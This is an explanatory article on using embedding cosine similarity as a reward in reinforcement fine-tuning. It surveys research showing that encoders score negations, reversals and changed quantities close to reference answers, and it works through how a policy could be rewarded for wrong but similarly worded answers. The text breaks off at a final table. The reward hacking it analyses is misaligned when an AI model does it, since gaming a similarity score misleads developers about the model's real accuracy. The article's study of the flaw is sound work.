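# Embedding cosine similarity as a training reward: negation, factual errors and how a model can exploit them

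## How embedding similarity becomes a reward

Embedding cosine similarity measures how alike two texts are. A neural network turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Search engines have long used it to find documents close to a query. A less settled use is training language models. A developer stores a good answer with each training question, scores the model's answer by its similarity to the stored one, and uses that score as the reward that training tries to increase.

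Cosine similarity measures how close an answer is to the stored answer, not whether it is correct, so an answer that denies the stored one, changes a dose or names the wrong person may keep nearly the same score. Discussions of this fault often combine three claims that need separate evidence: that the network does not represent the error at all, that it represents the error but the cosine barely reflects it, and that a model in training will exploit the gap. Researchers call this last outcome reward hacking, meaning that the measured reward rises while the model does the intended task no better. Telling these claims apart takes some familiarity with how the reward is calculated, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

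### From a text to a vector

An encoder is a network that converts a text into a vector, called the text's embedding. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each one. These vectors depend on context, so "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". Pooling then reduces the token vectors to a single vector, which has the same number of entries however long the text is. Many encoders average the token vectors, while others keep only the vector of one token, usually the first or the last. Finally, the encoder (or the code around it) divides the pooled vector by its length, so that every embedding has length one.

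Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but three are enough for an example. Suppose a reference answer (the answer stored with the training prompt) has three tokens with the vectors (3, 1, 2), (1, 3, 0) and (2, 2, 1). Their average is (2, 2, 1), which has length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. Dividing the average by its length gives the answer's embedding, roughly (0.67, 0.67, 0.33).

For two vectors a and b, the cosine similarity is

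cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b is the dot product (multiply matching coordinates, then add) and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The result lies between −1 and 1. If both vectors already have length one, the denominator is 1 and the cosine is just the dot product.

If the model's answer has the pooled embedding (1, 2, 2), which also has length 3, its dot product with the reference is 2 + 4 + 2 = 8. The cosine is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees. A text on another subject might have the pooled embedding (2, −2, 1), whose cosine with the reference is 1/9, or about 0.11.

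The vector (2, 1, 2) also has a cosine of 8/9 with the reference, although it points in a different direction from (1, 2, 2). Cosine measures the size of the angle between an answer and the reference, but not the direction in which the answer differs. An encoder could therefore place a harmless rewording and a serious error in clearly different positions, and the two could still earn the same score. Equal scores therefore don't show that the encoder failed to represent the error.

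### One step of training

Reinforcement fine-tuning adjusts a working language model using scores instead of examples to copy. The model being trained is called the policy because training changes its probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The grader is the function that gives each answer a numerical score.

One step runs as follows. The training program takes a prompt from the dataset and samples several answers to it from the policy. The grader scores every answer. In the case at hand it embeds the answer, takes the cosine with the embedding of the reference answer, and returns that number, perhaps after some rescaling. Call the result an embedding reward. The program then has to decide which of these scores count as good. A popular way, which comes from a method named group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is to judge each answer against the others for the same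 prompt. With G answers and rewards r₁ to r_G, the group-normalized advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation.

Suppose the prompt asks what causes scurvy, and the reference answer is "Scurvy results from a lack of vitamin C." The cosines below are invented to show the arithmetic, and the values real encoders give such answers would have to be measured.

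| Sampled answer | Cosine with reference | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A lack of vitamin C causes scurvy. | 0.92 | +0.97 |
| Scurvy results from a lack of vitamin D. | 0.88 | +0.65 |
| Not getting enough ascorbic acid. | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Sailors got it on long voyages. | 0.60 | −1.62 |

The mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation about 0.123. The update then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. In symbols, the program moves the policy's parameters θ along

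(1/G) Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer yᵢ on prompt x, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. Implementations usually cap how far one step can move the policy, and many add a penalty for drifting from the original model. With the invented numbers, the step would make the vitamin D answer more likely and leave the correct answer about ascorbic acid roughly where it was.

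The first important feature of the formula is that adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. If the cosines in the table were 0.812, 0.808, 0.800 and 0.780, the last column would stay exactly the same. An encoder that gives high cosines to nearly everything therefore does little harm in itself. The advantages depend on the order of the answers within a group and the relative gaps between them, and dividing by the standard deviation scales up even tiny gaps. If a wrong answer scores 0.01 below a right one and nothing else separates the group, training clearly favours the right one. But if differences in phrasing move the score by 0.03, they can easily outweigh the effect of the error.

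The other feature is that the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward, since every numerator is zero. Likewise, if one component of a mixed reward is constant within the group, it drops out when the program subtracts the mean. *Custom reward functions for multi-turn reinforcement learning with Amazon Nova Forge* (2026), from Amazon Web Services, describes a similar problem in a real run, where the component with the highest weight contributed no learning signal.

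The policy receives only one number per answer. It never sees the reference answer or an explanation of its score, and no gradient passes through the encoder. AWS describes the same loop for its own service, which sends candidate answers to the customer's scoring function, receives scores back, and repeats the cycle thousands of times. Over that many repetitions, even a small bias in the scores can add up.

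### Why developers choose this reward

One obvious reason to use embedding similarity is that it takes less compute than a language model judge. The program can embed each reference answer once and store the vector, so each new answer needs only one pass through an encoder, which is typically far smaller than the judge. Training requires many scores. In *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, Greenblatt describes a small demonstration run of five passes over 300 topics, which would require 12,000 scores with, for illustration, eight answers per topic on each pass. Using a judge can also be expensive. The sample grader in AWS's *实现奖励功能*, a Chinese-language guide to implementing reward functions, calls a hosted language model once for every answer, and AWS advises customers to monitor their spending and request a higher quota for large workloads.

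A cosine is also continuous, which the hosted services recommend in a reward. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to the scoring functions on its platform, advises developers to "produce a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp", and AWS likewise argues for partial credit over all-or-nothing scoring. When every sampled answer to a hard prompt fails, a pass/fail grader scores them all zero, so the advantage formula gives every answer an advantage of zero and the step is wasted. A cosine almost always ranks the answers, but this helps only if raising the score moves the model towards correct answers. Both companies put a warning about reward hacking next to their advice on smoothness.

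Embedding similarity can also give credit for paraphrase. An exact string check fails "a shortage of ascorbic acid" when the reference has "a lack of vitamin C". Older text metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, also give that answer a lower score because they count the words and word sequences that the two texts share. An encoder trained on large amounts of text can place the two phrases close together, and any replacement for the embedding reward has to keep this advantage.

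A program can't verify the answers to many tasks. Code can be tested and a sum has one result, but a clinical explanation or a reply to a customer can be correct in many different wordings. OpenAI recommends its text similarity graders for such tasks, for instance when a dataset contains expert answers in paragraph form. A developer who has a few thousand of these answers but can't afford human graders has few cheap options, and cosine similarity takes perhaps ten lines of code.

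### Where a developer can use it

OpenAI offers cosine similarity as a ready-made option, though apparently not for training. As of August 2026, OpenAI's guide listed "cosine" among the text similarity metrics, computed with text-embedding-3-large, but marked it "Only available for evals", meaning for measuring a model and not for rewarding it. The technical reference for the fine-tuning interface, also called *Graders*, still listed "cosine" as a permitted value in late November 2026, without that restriction. This is probably because evaluation and fine-tuning share one definition of the grader, and the guide's explicit note is stronger evidence than a list of permitted values. Greenblatt, who tried the service about a month after OpenAI opened it to everyone, also reported that its text similarity grader did not support embedding models for reinforcement learning.

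A customer cannot easily get around the restriction with custom code either. OpenAI's Python graders run in a sealed environment with no network access, so they cannot call an external encoder. The installed packages include NumPy, scikit-learn and the language toolkit NLTK, but no library for neural sentence embeddings, and the uploaded code must stay below 256 kilobytes, far too little to hold the weights of even a small sentence encoder. Storing the reference embeddings in the dataset would not be enough, because the policy writes its answers during training and the grader would still have to embed them. Scikit-learn can compute a cosine between vectors of word counts, but this only measures word overlap and lacks the tolerance of paraphrase that makes embeddings attractive.

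Cosine similarity can still shape a model when it is used only for evaluation. Training runs save copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, and a team has to choose which one to release. Suppose the team has twenty checkpoints and releases the one with the highest average cosine on a held-out set. Between two equally accurate checkpoints, it will favour the one whose answers are worded more like the references. This pressure is much weaker than thousands of reward-driven updates, because no gradient flows from the score and the choice can only favour behaviour that training has already produced. But the team is still selecting on the same flawed measure, and the effect accumulates if it also uses the score to pick prompts, data mixtures and training settings.

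OpenAI has meanwhile been closing the products in question. According to its *Deprecations* list, OpenAI announced the retirement of Evals, its evaluation platform, on 3 June 2026. Existing evaluations would become read-only on 31 October, and the platform would shut down on 30 November. OpenAI's *Changelog* records no postponement between June and early November, and on 29 November Infobae's *OpenAI cerrará el 30 de noviembre Agent Builder* (2026) still gave the next day as the closing date for both Evals and Agent Builder, a visual tool for assembling AI agents. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI spegne Agent Builder* then reported that Agent Builder had closed on 30 November. That report does not cover Evals, so the evidence that Evals closed on time is strong but indirect.

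OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning more slowly. It stopped accepting organizations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, shut out organizations that had not recently used a fine-tuned model on 2 July, and will end new jobs for the remaining customers on 6 January 2027. Reinforcement fine-tuning may in practice have ended sooner. When Greenblatt tested it, the service worked only with o4-mini, and OpenAI scheduled both o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Unless OpenAI added another base model before then, customers have had no model to train this way since that date.

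Microsoft sells a closely related service through its own cloud. The June 2026 version of Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists almost the same text similarity metrics, but not cosine similarity. The service's Python graders also lack network access and offer the same packages. One possible way around these limits is an "endpoint grader", which sends the answer to a remote web address and receives a score. A customer could run any encoder at that address. But the feature was in private preview, without a published interface, so few customers could use it.

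AWS is the most permissive of the three. Its model-hosting service, Bedrock, lets customers supply the reward as a Lambda function, which is their own code that AWS runs on demand. The feature began with one of Amazon's own models, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds reinforcement fine-tuning* announced, and later extended to models with openly available weights. Such a function can almost certainly call an encoder, though this is an inference from the permissions, since none of AWS's guides to reward functions gives an example. According to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models*, the function may integrate external APIs and call Bedrock models as judges, and it can run for up to fifteen minutes. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* also allows external APIs. The sample permissions in AWS's Chinese-language guide cover every foundation model in Bedrock,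 and Bedrock's catalogue includes embedding models.

The sample grader in that guide extracts the model's answer and the reference answer, asks a language model to rate their similarity between 0 and 1, and returns the rating as the reward. Replacing that request with two encoder calls and a dot product would turn the grader into an embedding reward, and the rest of the program could stay as it is. The change would lose AWS's instruction to give 0 to answers that are "completely different or contradictory", because a cosine calculation can't take instructions. That loss would matter for the guide's example data, where the question is whether a company has a dedicated security team and the reference answer has two fields, a verdict of "No" and an explanation in prose. When both are present, the sample code compares only the explanation, so the score ignores the verdict, the one field that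 an exact check could verify.

Some smaller services also run customers' code. In a comment on Greenblatt's post, someone affiliated with RunRL, a company that trains models to order, wrote that its service works with any open model and accepts arbitrary Python files as rewards. The commenter did not mention embeddings, but a file that loads an encoder would seem to work if the service provides the packages and memory it needs.

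Teams that run their own training face none of these limits. Their grader is an ordinary function that runs alongside the training program, and it can load any encoder that fits in memory, including one the team trained itself. Most published experiments with similarity rewards use this setup. The developer also has to decide which encoder to use, whether to embed the whole answer or only its conclusion, and whether the cosine is the entire reward or one term among several, all of which a hosted menu would have fixed.

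## Negation: how close a statement sits to its denial

An easy first test of any encoder is to add "not" to the reference answer and measure how far the cosine similarity falls. It usually falls only a little, and the negated answer often scores higher than a paraphrase of the original. Practitioners often call embeddings "blind to negation", a phrase that covers several faults requiring different remedies.

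### Three senses of blindness

Blindness to negation could mean that the encoder does not represent polarity, which is whether a statement affirms or denies its content. The embeddings of a statement and its denial would then be identical, or would differ in ways not consistently related to negation, and no method of comparing them could detect the negation. Researchers test for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell affirmative from negated sentences using only their embeddings.

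It could also mean that the vector does hold polarity but the cosine gives it little weight. For two vectors of length one,

1 − cos(a, b) = ½ Σₖ (aₖ − bₖ)²

where the sum runs over the coordinates. Suppose that negating a sentence flips one coordinate from 0.14 to −0.14 and leaves the rest alone. The squared difference is about 0.08, so the cosine is 0.96. Now suppose that rewording the same sentence leaves that coordinate untouched but shifts 96 others by 0.05 each, some up and some down. These squared differences add up to 0.24, and the cosine is 0.88. The sign of a single coordinate would identify the denial every time, yet the cosine puts the denial well ahead of the paraphrase.

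People also use the word for a problem with thresholds. Cosine similarity might reliably rank a paraphrase above a denial when both share equally many words with the reference, yet no fixed cut-off would let a grader separate paraphrases from denials. Suppose a closely worded paraphrase scores 0.97 and a closely worded denial 0.93, while a freely worded paraphrase scores 0.76 and a freely worded denial 0.70 (all invented). A cut-off of 0.95 rejects the free paraphrase, and a cut-off of 0.73 accepts the close denial. An embedding reward has the same problem even without a cut-off, because the close denial gets a larger advantage than the free paraphrase when both are in the same group.

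### How high denials score

In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) tested eight widely used general-purpose encoders on the Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark, which contains English sentence pairs that human annotators rated for similarity. An automatic tool created a denial of the first sentence in each pair by adding or removing a verbal negation. Cao then compared the first sentence's cosine similarity to its partner with its cosine similarity to its denial.

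Annotators rated the similarity of one benchmark pair, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the nine encoders whose cosines Cao lists for this example, eight scored the first sentence as closer to its denial than to the near-paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two as equally close.

| Encoder | Near-paraphrase | Denial |
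|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Over the whole dataset, the result depended on how similar the partner was to the original sentence. When annotators rated the partner's similarity at 0.2 or less, the denial was nearer in 99.27% of cases, as expected, since the partner was about something else. For ratings between 0.6 and 0.8, the denial was nearer in 51.57% of cases. Even above 0.8, where the partner should mean much the same as the original, the partner was nearer in only 77.25% of cases, and the denial was nearer in almost a quarter.

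The annotators' instructions help explain this. A rating of 0.6 means that two texts are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information, and the encoders give a statement and its denial a similarity of about 0.6 or slightly higher. Cao points out that such a scale mostly measures shared topic. An encoder can therefore score very well on the benchmark while placing statements close to their denials, so a developer who chooses one by its benchmark score learns little about how it handles negation.

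*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) controlled the errors more finely. Its program parses a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one element, and generates a new sentence from the altered graph. It then runs a separate natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text entails, contradicts or leaves open another, and keeps only the altered sentences that the model confidently labels as contradictions. Two human annotators checked 200 of the remaining pairs and found that the meaning had changed in nearly all. Li and colleagues then gave 29 encoders the original sentence, a true paraphrase and the altered sentence, and counted how often the altered sentence scored at least as high as the paraphrase.

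| Edit | How often the altered sentence matched or beat the paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Replace a word with its antonym | 30.96% |
| Negate part of the sentence | 29.17% |
| Swap roles, so that the tiger bites the snake | 20.84% |
| Delete a detail | 10.33% |
| Replace a word with a more general one | 8.69% |

The encoders erred most often on opposites and negations. The bottom two rows are harder to interpret. Deleting a detail or using a broader word rarely contradicts the original, so the filter probably kept an unusual selection of those edits.

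*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives only one example, a 44-word sentence announcing that additional money for Fulbright grants "may be available", embedded with the SONAR encoder. Inserting "very well" after "may" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original. Inserting "not" instead gave 0.98. The 0.96 sentence is not quite a paraphrase, since "may very well" is stronger than "may". It also matters that the denial adds one word while the other version adds two.

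*Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (Blagec, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports a preliminary test on biomedical sentences in which encoders could estimate similarity well but could not tell contradictions from near-equivalents. *No means 'No'* reports cosines of about 0.99 between sentences and their denials for three biomedical language models, BioBERT, PubMedBERT and BioELECTRA. That figure is hard to interpret without the same models' cosines for unrelated sentences, which might also be very high.

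### The words two texts share

Some of the early results are too poor to be explained by insensitivity to negation. *It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases* (Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann, 2022) introduced the SemAntoNeg benchmark, in which an encoder has to find the equivalent of a sentence such as "I'm guilty" among three candidates: "I'm innocent", "I'm not guilty" and "I'm not innocent". Random guessing gets 33.3% right, but all-MiniLM-L6-v2, then the most downloaded encoder in a popular library, got 1.9%.

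Random guessing would be right about a third of the time, so an encoder that is wrong 98% of the time must be following something that reliably favors a wrong candidate. The correct candidate always differs from the input by two edits, an added or deleted "not" and a switched adjective, while each wrong candidate differs by only one. An encoder that prefers the sentence with the fewest changes will therefore fail almost every item. Vahtola and colleagues found the same problem in another encoder, which tended to choose the candidate that shared the most words with the input. Newer encoders do better on this benchmark, averaging 58.64% in Cao's tests. In the original study, the best encoder trained on NLI data reached 93.6%.

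Most tests of negation confound meaning with lexical overlap, the share of words two texts have in common. Negating a sentence changes only a word or two, while a proper paraphrase replaces most of the words. If the negated sentence scores higher than the paraphrase, the encoder may be insensitive to "not", or the "not" may have lowered the score, but by less than the paraphrase's many word changes did.

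Li and colleagues drew their paraphrases from two sources and used the same program to produce the altered sentences for both. The paraphrases from PAWS reuse nearly all the original words, with an average word similarity of 0.9, while those written by ChatGPT are freer, with an average of 0.4. All 29 encoders did worse with the freer paraphrases. On a combined accuracy score from 0 to 1, bge-base-en-v1.5 fell from 0.95 with the PAWS paraphrases to 0.69 with the ChatGPT ones, and all-MiniLM-L12-v2 fell from 0.92 to 0.56. With such large differences and more than 13,000 test items, wording probably accounts for most of the drop, though the sources also differ in subject matter, which may account for some of it.

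Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) had already held word overlap nearly constant in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*. They made minimal changes to each of 1,000 sentences from Reddit comments, for instance replacing a word with a synonym or negating the main verb. They then measured the cosine between each original and its variants with 60 encoders, adjusting for each encoder's average over random sentence pairs. For a small encoder trained on questions and answers, the adjusted cosine was 0.973 for negation and 0.922 for synonyms. For two larger general-purpose encoders based on MPNet, it was about 0.90 to 0.91 for negation and 0.92 for synonyms. For encoders trained on a lot of NLI data, negated sentences scored far below synonym replacements. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the training data largely determine which kinds of sentence an encoder treats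 as similar.

Even this test slightly favors negation, because a synonym replaces one of the original words, while a negation usually only adds one. Averaged GloVe vectors, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context, show the effect clearly. They scored negated sentences at 0.988 and sentences with a synonym at 0.861, as one would expect, since adding one vector to an average of about a dozen barely changes it. So some of the high scores for negation in this test come from simply adding a word, and a fairer test has to match the number of words changed.

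### A test with matched pairs

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, built a test that compares reversals of a sentence with faithful rewrites of it. Frias measures word overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. A typical reversal has an index of about 0.72 with the original sentence, while a faithful complete rewrite has about 0.06. If cosine similarity depends on wording at all, the reversals are bound to have an advantage in this test.

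Frias therefore used matched pairs, which differ in meaning while overlap stays equal. Each anchor sentence gets four variants, covering both meanings in both close and distant wording. With the scurvy sentence from earlier as the anchor ("Scurvy results from a lack of vitamin C"), an invented set might look like this, with the Jaccard index in brackets:

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
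| Same meaning | Scurvy results from a shortage of vitamin C. (0.78) | People who eat too little ascorbic acid get this disease. (0) |
| Opposite meaning | Scurvy results from a surplus of vitamin C. (0.78) | People who eat too much ascorbic acid get this disease. (0) |

A naive test compares the "surplus" sentence with the "too little" sentence, so one is closer to the anchor in meaning and the other is closer in wording. A matched test compares "surplus" with "shortage", and "too much" with "too little". Because every anchor has all four variants, the same data can show how strongly the cosine responds to wording and to meaning.

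The corpus has 80 pairs, with ten anchors for each of two tasks. The tasks are to tell whether two hypotheses are the same and whether a rewritten instruction keeps its constraint. Frias balanced the overlap without running any encoder, so no encoder's behaviour could influence the choice of sentences. Frias then tested nine configurations of seven encoders.

The main measure is the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random pair with the same meaning has a higher cosine than a random pair with opposite meanings. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is a perfectly reversed one. Under the naive comparison, the AUROC was 0.000 in 13 of the 18 results (nine configurations on two tasks) and at most 0.040 in the other five. In those 13 cases, every one of the ten faithful rewrites scored below every one of the ten reversals. This is unlikely to be chance, because if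 each anchor were equally likely to favour its rewrite or its reversal, all ten would agree only about twice in a thousand tries.

Under the balanced design, the same configurations scored between 0.440 and 0.815, with a median of about 0.73 or 0.74 depending on the task. None still produced a perfectly reversed ranking. Frias also separately compared reversals and paraphrases that both had an overlap of about 0.72 with the anchor. The two strongest encoders, from the bge and mxbai families, scored 0.79 to 0.90 on that comparison, but only eight of all 18 comparisons of this kind were clearly better than chance.

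Wording had a much more consistent effect. When Frias compared closely and distantly worded variants of the same meaning, every configuration ranked the closely worded ones higher, with an AUROC of at least 0.975. Frias deliberately made the difference in wording large. With a smaller difference, the AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.93, but every encoder was still clearly sensitive to wording.

Frias suggests that the belief that embeddings cannot represent negation may have come from the naive comparison. The biomedical study by Blagec and colleagues would fit this account. According to Frias, its negated and antonym pairs scored above truly similar pairs with every model, at average cosines of 0.93 to 0.999, and it used naturally assembled sentences in which reversals would be expected to have the higher overlap. The explanation seems right for much of the literature, and the drop that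 Li and colleagues found with free paraphrases supports it with far more data than Frias had. But it doesn't explain every encoder's results. In the nearly matched test by Chiang and colleagues, many older encoders still ranked a negated sentence above a synonym, and some of Frias's own configurations stayed at chance after balancing.

The confounder is also easy to miss. Twice during the project, Frias had a headline result that later turned out to come from unmatched wording. In one, reversals appeared to move the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times less than restatements did in all 180 cases. When Frias held overlap constant, reversals moved the embedding more than restatements did in 29 of 36 comparisons.

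Matching helps a researcher see what an encoder can do, but a grader in use has no matched pairs. For each configuration and task, Frias calculated the cut-off that best separated right from wrong among closely worded variants, and again among distant ones. The two cut-offs differed by 0.11 to 0.56 on the cosine scale, with a median of 0.264. Using one cut-off for both lowered balanced accuracy by 0.05 to 0.15. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on right and wrong items, and 0.5 is chance level. Frias also tried five thresholds between 0.30 and 0.95, taken from real software and vendor advice. No combination of encoder, threshold and task exceeded a balanced accuracy of 0.700, and the median was 0.525.

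One of these thresholds comes from LlamaIndex, a software library for building applications on language models. Its evaluator, which closely resembles the graders discussed here, accepts an answer if its cosine with a reference answer is at least 0.8. On Frias's sentences, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. Its acceptance rate for right answers was at most 17.5 percentage points higher.

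### A check that caught nothing

Frias also audited a drift guard in a working system. The guard compares an instruction with a rewritten version and raises an alarm if their cosine falls below 0.60. It used the encoder nomic-embed-text-v1.5, with vectors cut down to 256 coordinates. It raised no alarm for any of the 56 rewrites Frias tested that broke the instruction's meaning. One of these, with a cosine of 0.9608, turned "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer the drug.

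The guard caught none of the 56 broken rewrites, and much of that failure comes from a badly placed threshold. The threshold was 0.60, but the lowest cosine among the broken rewrites was 0.832. The guard also approved all 15 faithful rewrites in the test. More seriously, moving the threshold would hardly have helped. Even with the cut-off chosen by looking at the test data, balanced accuracy stayed below 0.58. The same encoder also stayed near chance on the matched pairs when it kept all its coordinates, so shortening the vectors was not to blame.

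The guard did worst on kinds of error that were not expected to be the hardest. The figures below are AUROCs for telling faithful rewrites from broken ones, on two sets of sentences written in separate sessions.

| Change to the instruction | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken an obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Change a quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negate | 0.433 | 0.442 |
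| Delete a constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Negated rewrites outscored faithful ones at a rate close to chance, while rewrites that weakened an obligation or changed a quantity almost always outscored them. A plausible reason is that "must" and "should" appear in much the same contexts, as do different numbers, so swapping them barely changes the embedding. The 56 broken rewrites were spread over several kinds of change, so each figure rests on few sentences and the order could easily differ in a larger test. Still, the results suggest that a developer who tests a grader only on negation may miss the errors it handles worst. Wrong numbers are common enough in model answers to need separate evidence.

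Frias first wrote down pass marks and predictions, then tested the repairs that practitioners would probably try. Replacing the encoder with mxbai, one of the two that had done best on matched pairs, gave 0.485 on the guard's first set of sentences and 0.433 on the second, where 0.5 is chance. The guard's sentences, like most real text, are not matched for word overlap, so even an encoder that can tell a reversal from a paraphrase at equal overlap gives the closely worded reversal the higher score.

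Frias also tried to correct for shared wording by fitting a logistic regression to both the cosine and the Jaccard index, so that a high cosine would count for less when the wording was nearly identical. Frias predicted that it would pass, but it scored 0.750 on the first set and only 0.533 on the second. The relation between wording and meaning had changed in the second set. Faithful rewrites had a Jaccard index between 0.11 and 0.50 in the first set and between 0.06 and 0.79 in the second, so a correction learned from one author's habits no longer fitted. An NLI model that read both sentences together had an AUROC of 0.831 on the first set and 0.533 on the second. The uncertainty on the second result is wide, from 0.36 to 0.71, so this model remains unproven, but the result does not rule out such models.

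The failure of the combined formula is probably the most discouraging of these results for an embedding reward. The policy's wording changes throughout training, so a correction that subtracts the effect of wording from the reward, if fitted to the policy's answers at the start, may not fit them a thousand steps later.

The study has weaknesses, most of which Frias acknowledges. It has one author and one annotator. Each cell of the design has only ten pairs, so many individual results cannot be distinguished from chance. One language model generated the sentences, nearly all of them short instructions about software or clinical work, and the second set came from an isolated session rather than an independent person. AI agents, not outside researchers, reviewed the main claims, and no other group has replicated them. The contrast between 0.000 and 0.440 or more is too large to be a fluke of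 ten anchors. The ranking of encoders, the order of the error types and exactly how each repair fails are much less certain.

### Whether the vector holds polarity

Frias's matched pairs are evidence against the claim that encoders do not represent polarity. The cosine is calculated from the two vectors alone, so if it separates reversals from equally close paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.90, the vectors must contain something related to the reversal. The cosine of the drift guard's encoder stayed at chance, but its vectors may still contain polarity, because cosine doesn't capture all the information in the vectors.

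Cao's other experiment addresses this more directly. Cao left the encoders unchanged and altered only the comparison, by giving each coordinate its own weight. To find the weights, Cao used triplets of a text, a paraphrase and a denial, with unit-length embeddings t, p and n. Coordinate k contributes

vₖ = tₖpₖ − tₖnₖ

to the lead of the paraphrase over the denial. Averaging vₖ over the training triplets shows which coordinates tend to favour the paraphrase, and the weight of each coordinate grows exponentially with its average. Stretching some coordinates and shrinking others cannot put information into a vector that was not there before.

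On SemAntoNeg, the weights raised average accuracy over the eight encoders from about 59% to 75% with 1,000 training samples, and to almost 74% with just 200. With weights learned from the similarity benchmark, Cao measured a drop of only about one point in the correlation with human similarity ratings.

But some of the gain on SemAntoNeg may come from the benchmark's regular pattern. Vahtola and colleagues had warned that a model trained on their items would quickly overfit to that pattern. When Cao instead learned the weights from simple negations in the similarity benchmark and applied them to SemAntoNeg, the average gain shrank to 2.4 points. The vector evidently encodes polarity, but weights that bring out one form of it may help little with another.

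*Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) also finds polarity in individual coordinates of embeddings from BERT, an older language model on which many encoders build. It compares sentences with and without a negation, and finds 13 coordinates that score at least 0.8 on a measure of how strongly a coordinate marks the change, including one that scores 0.9987. When a word is replaced with its antonym, more than 20 coordinates reach 0.8.

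Models that match texts with images show most clearly that representing negation is separate from scoring it. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, studied CLIP, which encodes images and text separately and compares the resulting embeddings by cosine similarity. For many objects X, they subtracted the embedding of "X" from the embedding of "not X". These differences had a cosine of 0.62 with each other, so "not" moves the text embedding in roughly the same direction whatever the object. Ranking images along that direction also tended to put those without the object first, with an AUROC of 0.70.

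Alshehri and colleagues found that embeddings encode negation but that the ordinary similarity score makes almost no use of it. Queries of the form "a dog" and "no dog" ranked the images in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94. For "no X" queries, an image without the object outscored one with it only about 12% of the time. The researchers then split each query's embedding into a part explained by the object's name alone and a remainder. When they amplified the remainder, images without the object scored higher about 66% of the time.

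They also found that for queries such as "neither an umbrella nor a person", the remainder itself favoured images that contained both, and amplifying it did not help. So an encoder that represents a simple "not" usefully can still represent a more complicated exclusion badly. These results all come from comparing text with images, and CLIP learned from image captions, which mostly describe what is there. The experiment shows that cosine similarity can fail to reflect polarity that a vector contains, but not how often this happens in the encoders a grader would use.

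Other recent studies of related kinds of model give similar results. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear classifier can find a negation direction inside CLIP's text encoder, most clearly in the middle layers, so the final embedding may carry less information about negation than earlier layers do. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) measures how far negating a text moves its embedding, compared with naming a different sound, in models that match texts with audio. With distance defined as one minus the cosine, negation moved the embedding 0.30 times as far in one family of models and 0.12 times as far in another model. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), adjusting the internal activations of the language model Qwen3-4B during translation turned "This projector is unclear" into "This projector is clear". Qwen3-4B generates text and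 is not a sentence encoder, but several recent encoders are built from language models of the same kind, so they probably start with a usable signal for polarity.

### Why sampled answers resemble the unmatched case

The claim that encoders do not represent polarity is false in general, although it may be true of particular encoders or of complicated negations. There is good evidence that the cosine gives polarity little weight compared with wording, since several groups have found this with different methods and dozens of encoders. The evidence that no fixed threshold works is weaker and comes mostly from Frias's 80 pairs, but it would follow if wording moves the cosine more than meaning does.

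Training on an embedding reward would be fairly safe if the answers in each group were matched in wording, but the sampling doesn't ensure this. A wrong answer can be worded much more like the reference than a correct one is, because the question supplies much of the vocabulary. For the prompt "Is ibuprofen safe in late pregnancy?", the reference answer might be "Ibuprofen is not safe in late pregnancy." A wrong answer may well be "Ibuprofen is safe in late pregnancy", which differs only by leaving out "not". A correct answer such as "No, doctors advise against it at that stage" shares no words with the reference.

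Wrong answers can be freely worded too, so a real group will seldom be as lopsided as Frias's naive test. In Frias's data, the average gap in cosine between right and wrong variants ranged from 0.0009 to 0.087, depending on the encoder and task, while the best cut-off shifted by a median of 0.264 between close and distant wording. As a rough example of a less lopsided case, suppose that in a group of four answers, being right raises the cosine by 0.08, near the top of that range, and close wording raises it by 0.26.

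| Answer | Cosine | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right, close wording | 0.95 | +1.25 |
| Wrong, close wording | 0.87 | +0.66 |
| Right, free wording | 0.69 | −0.66 |
| Wrong, free wording | 0.61 | −1.25 |

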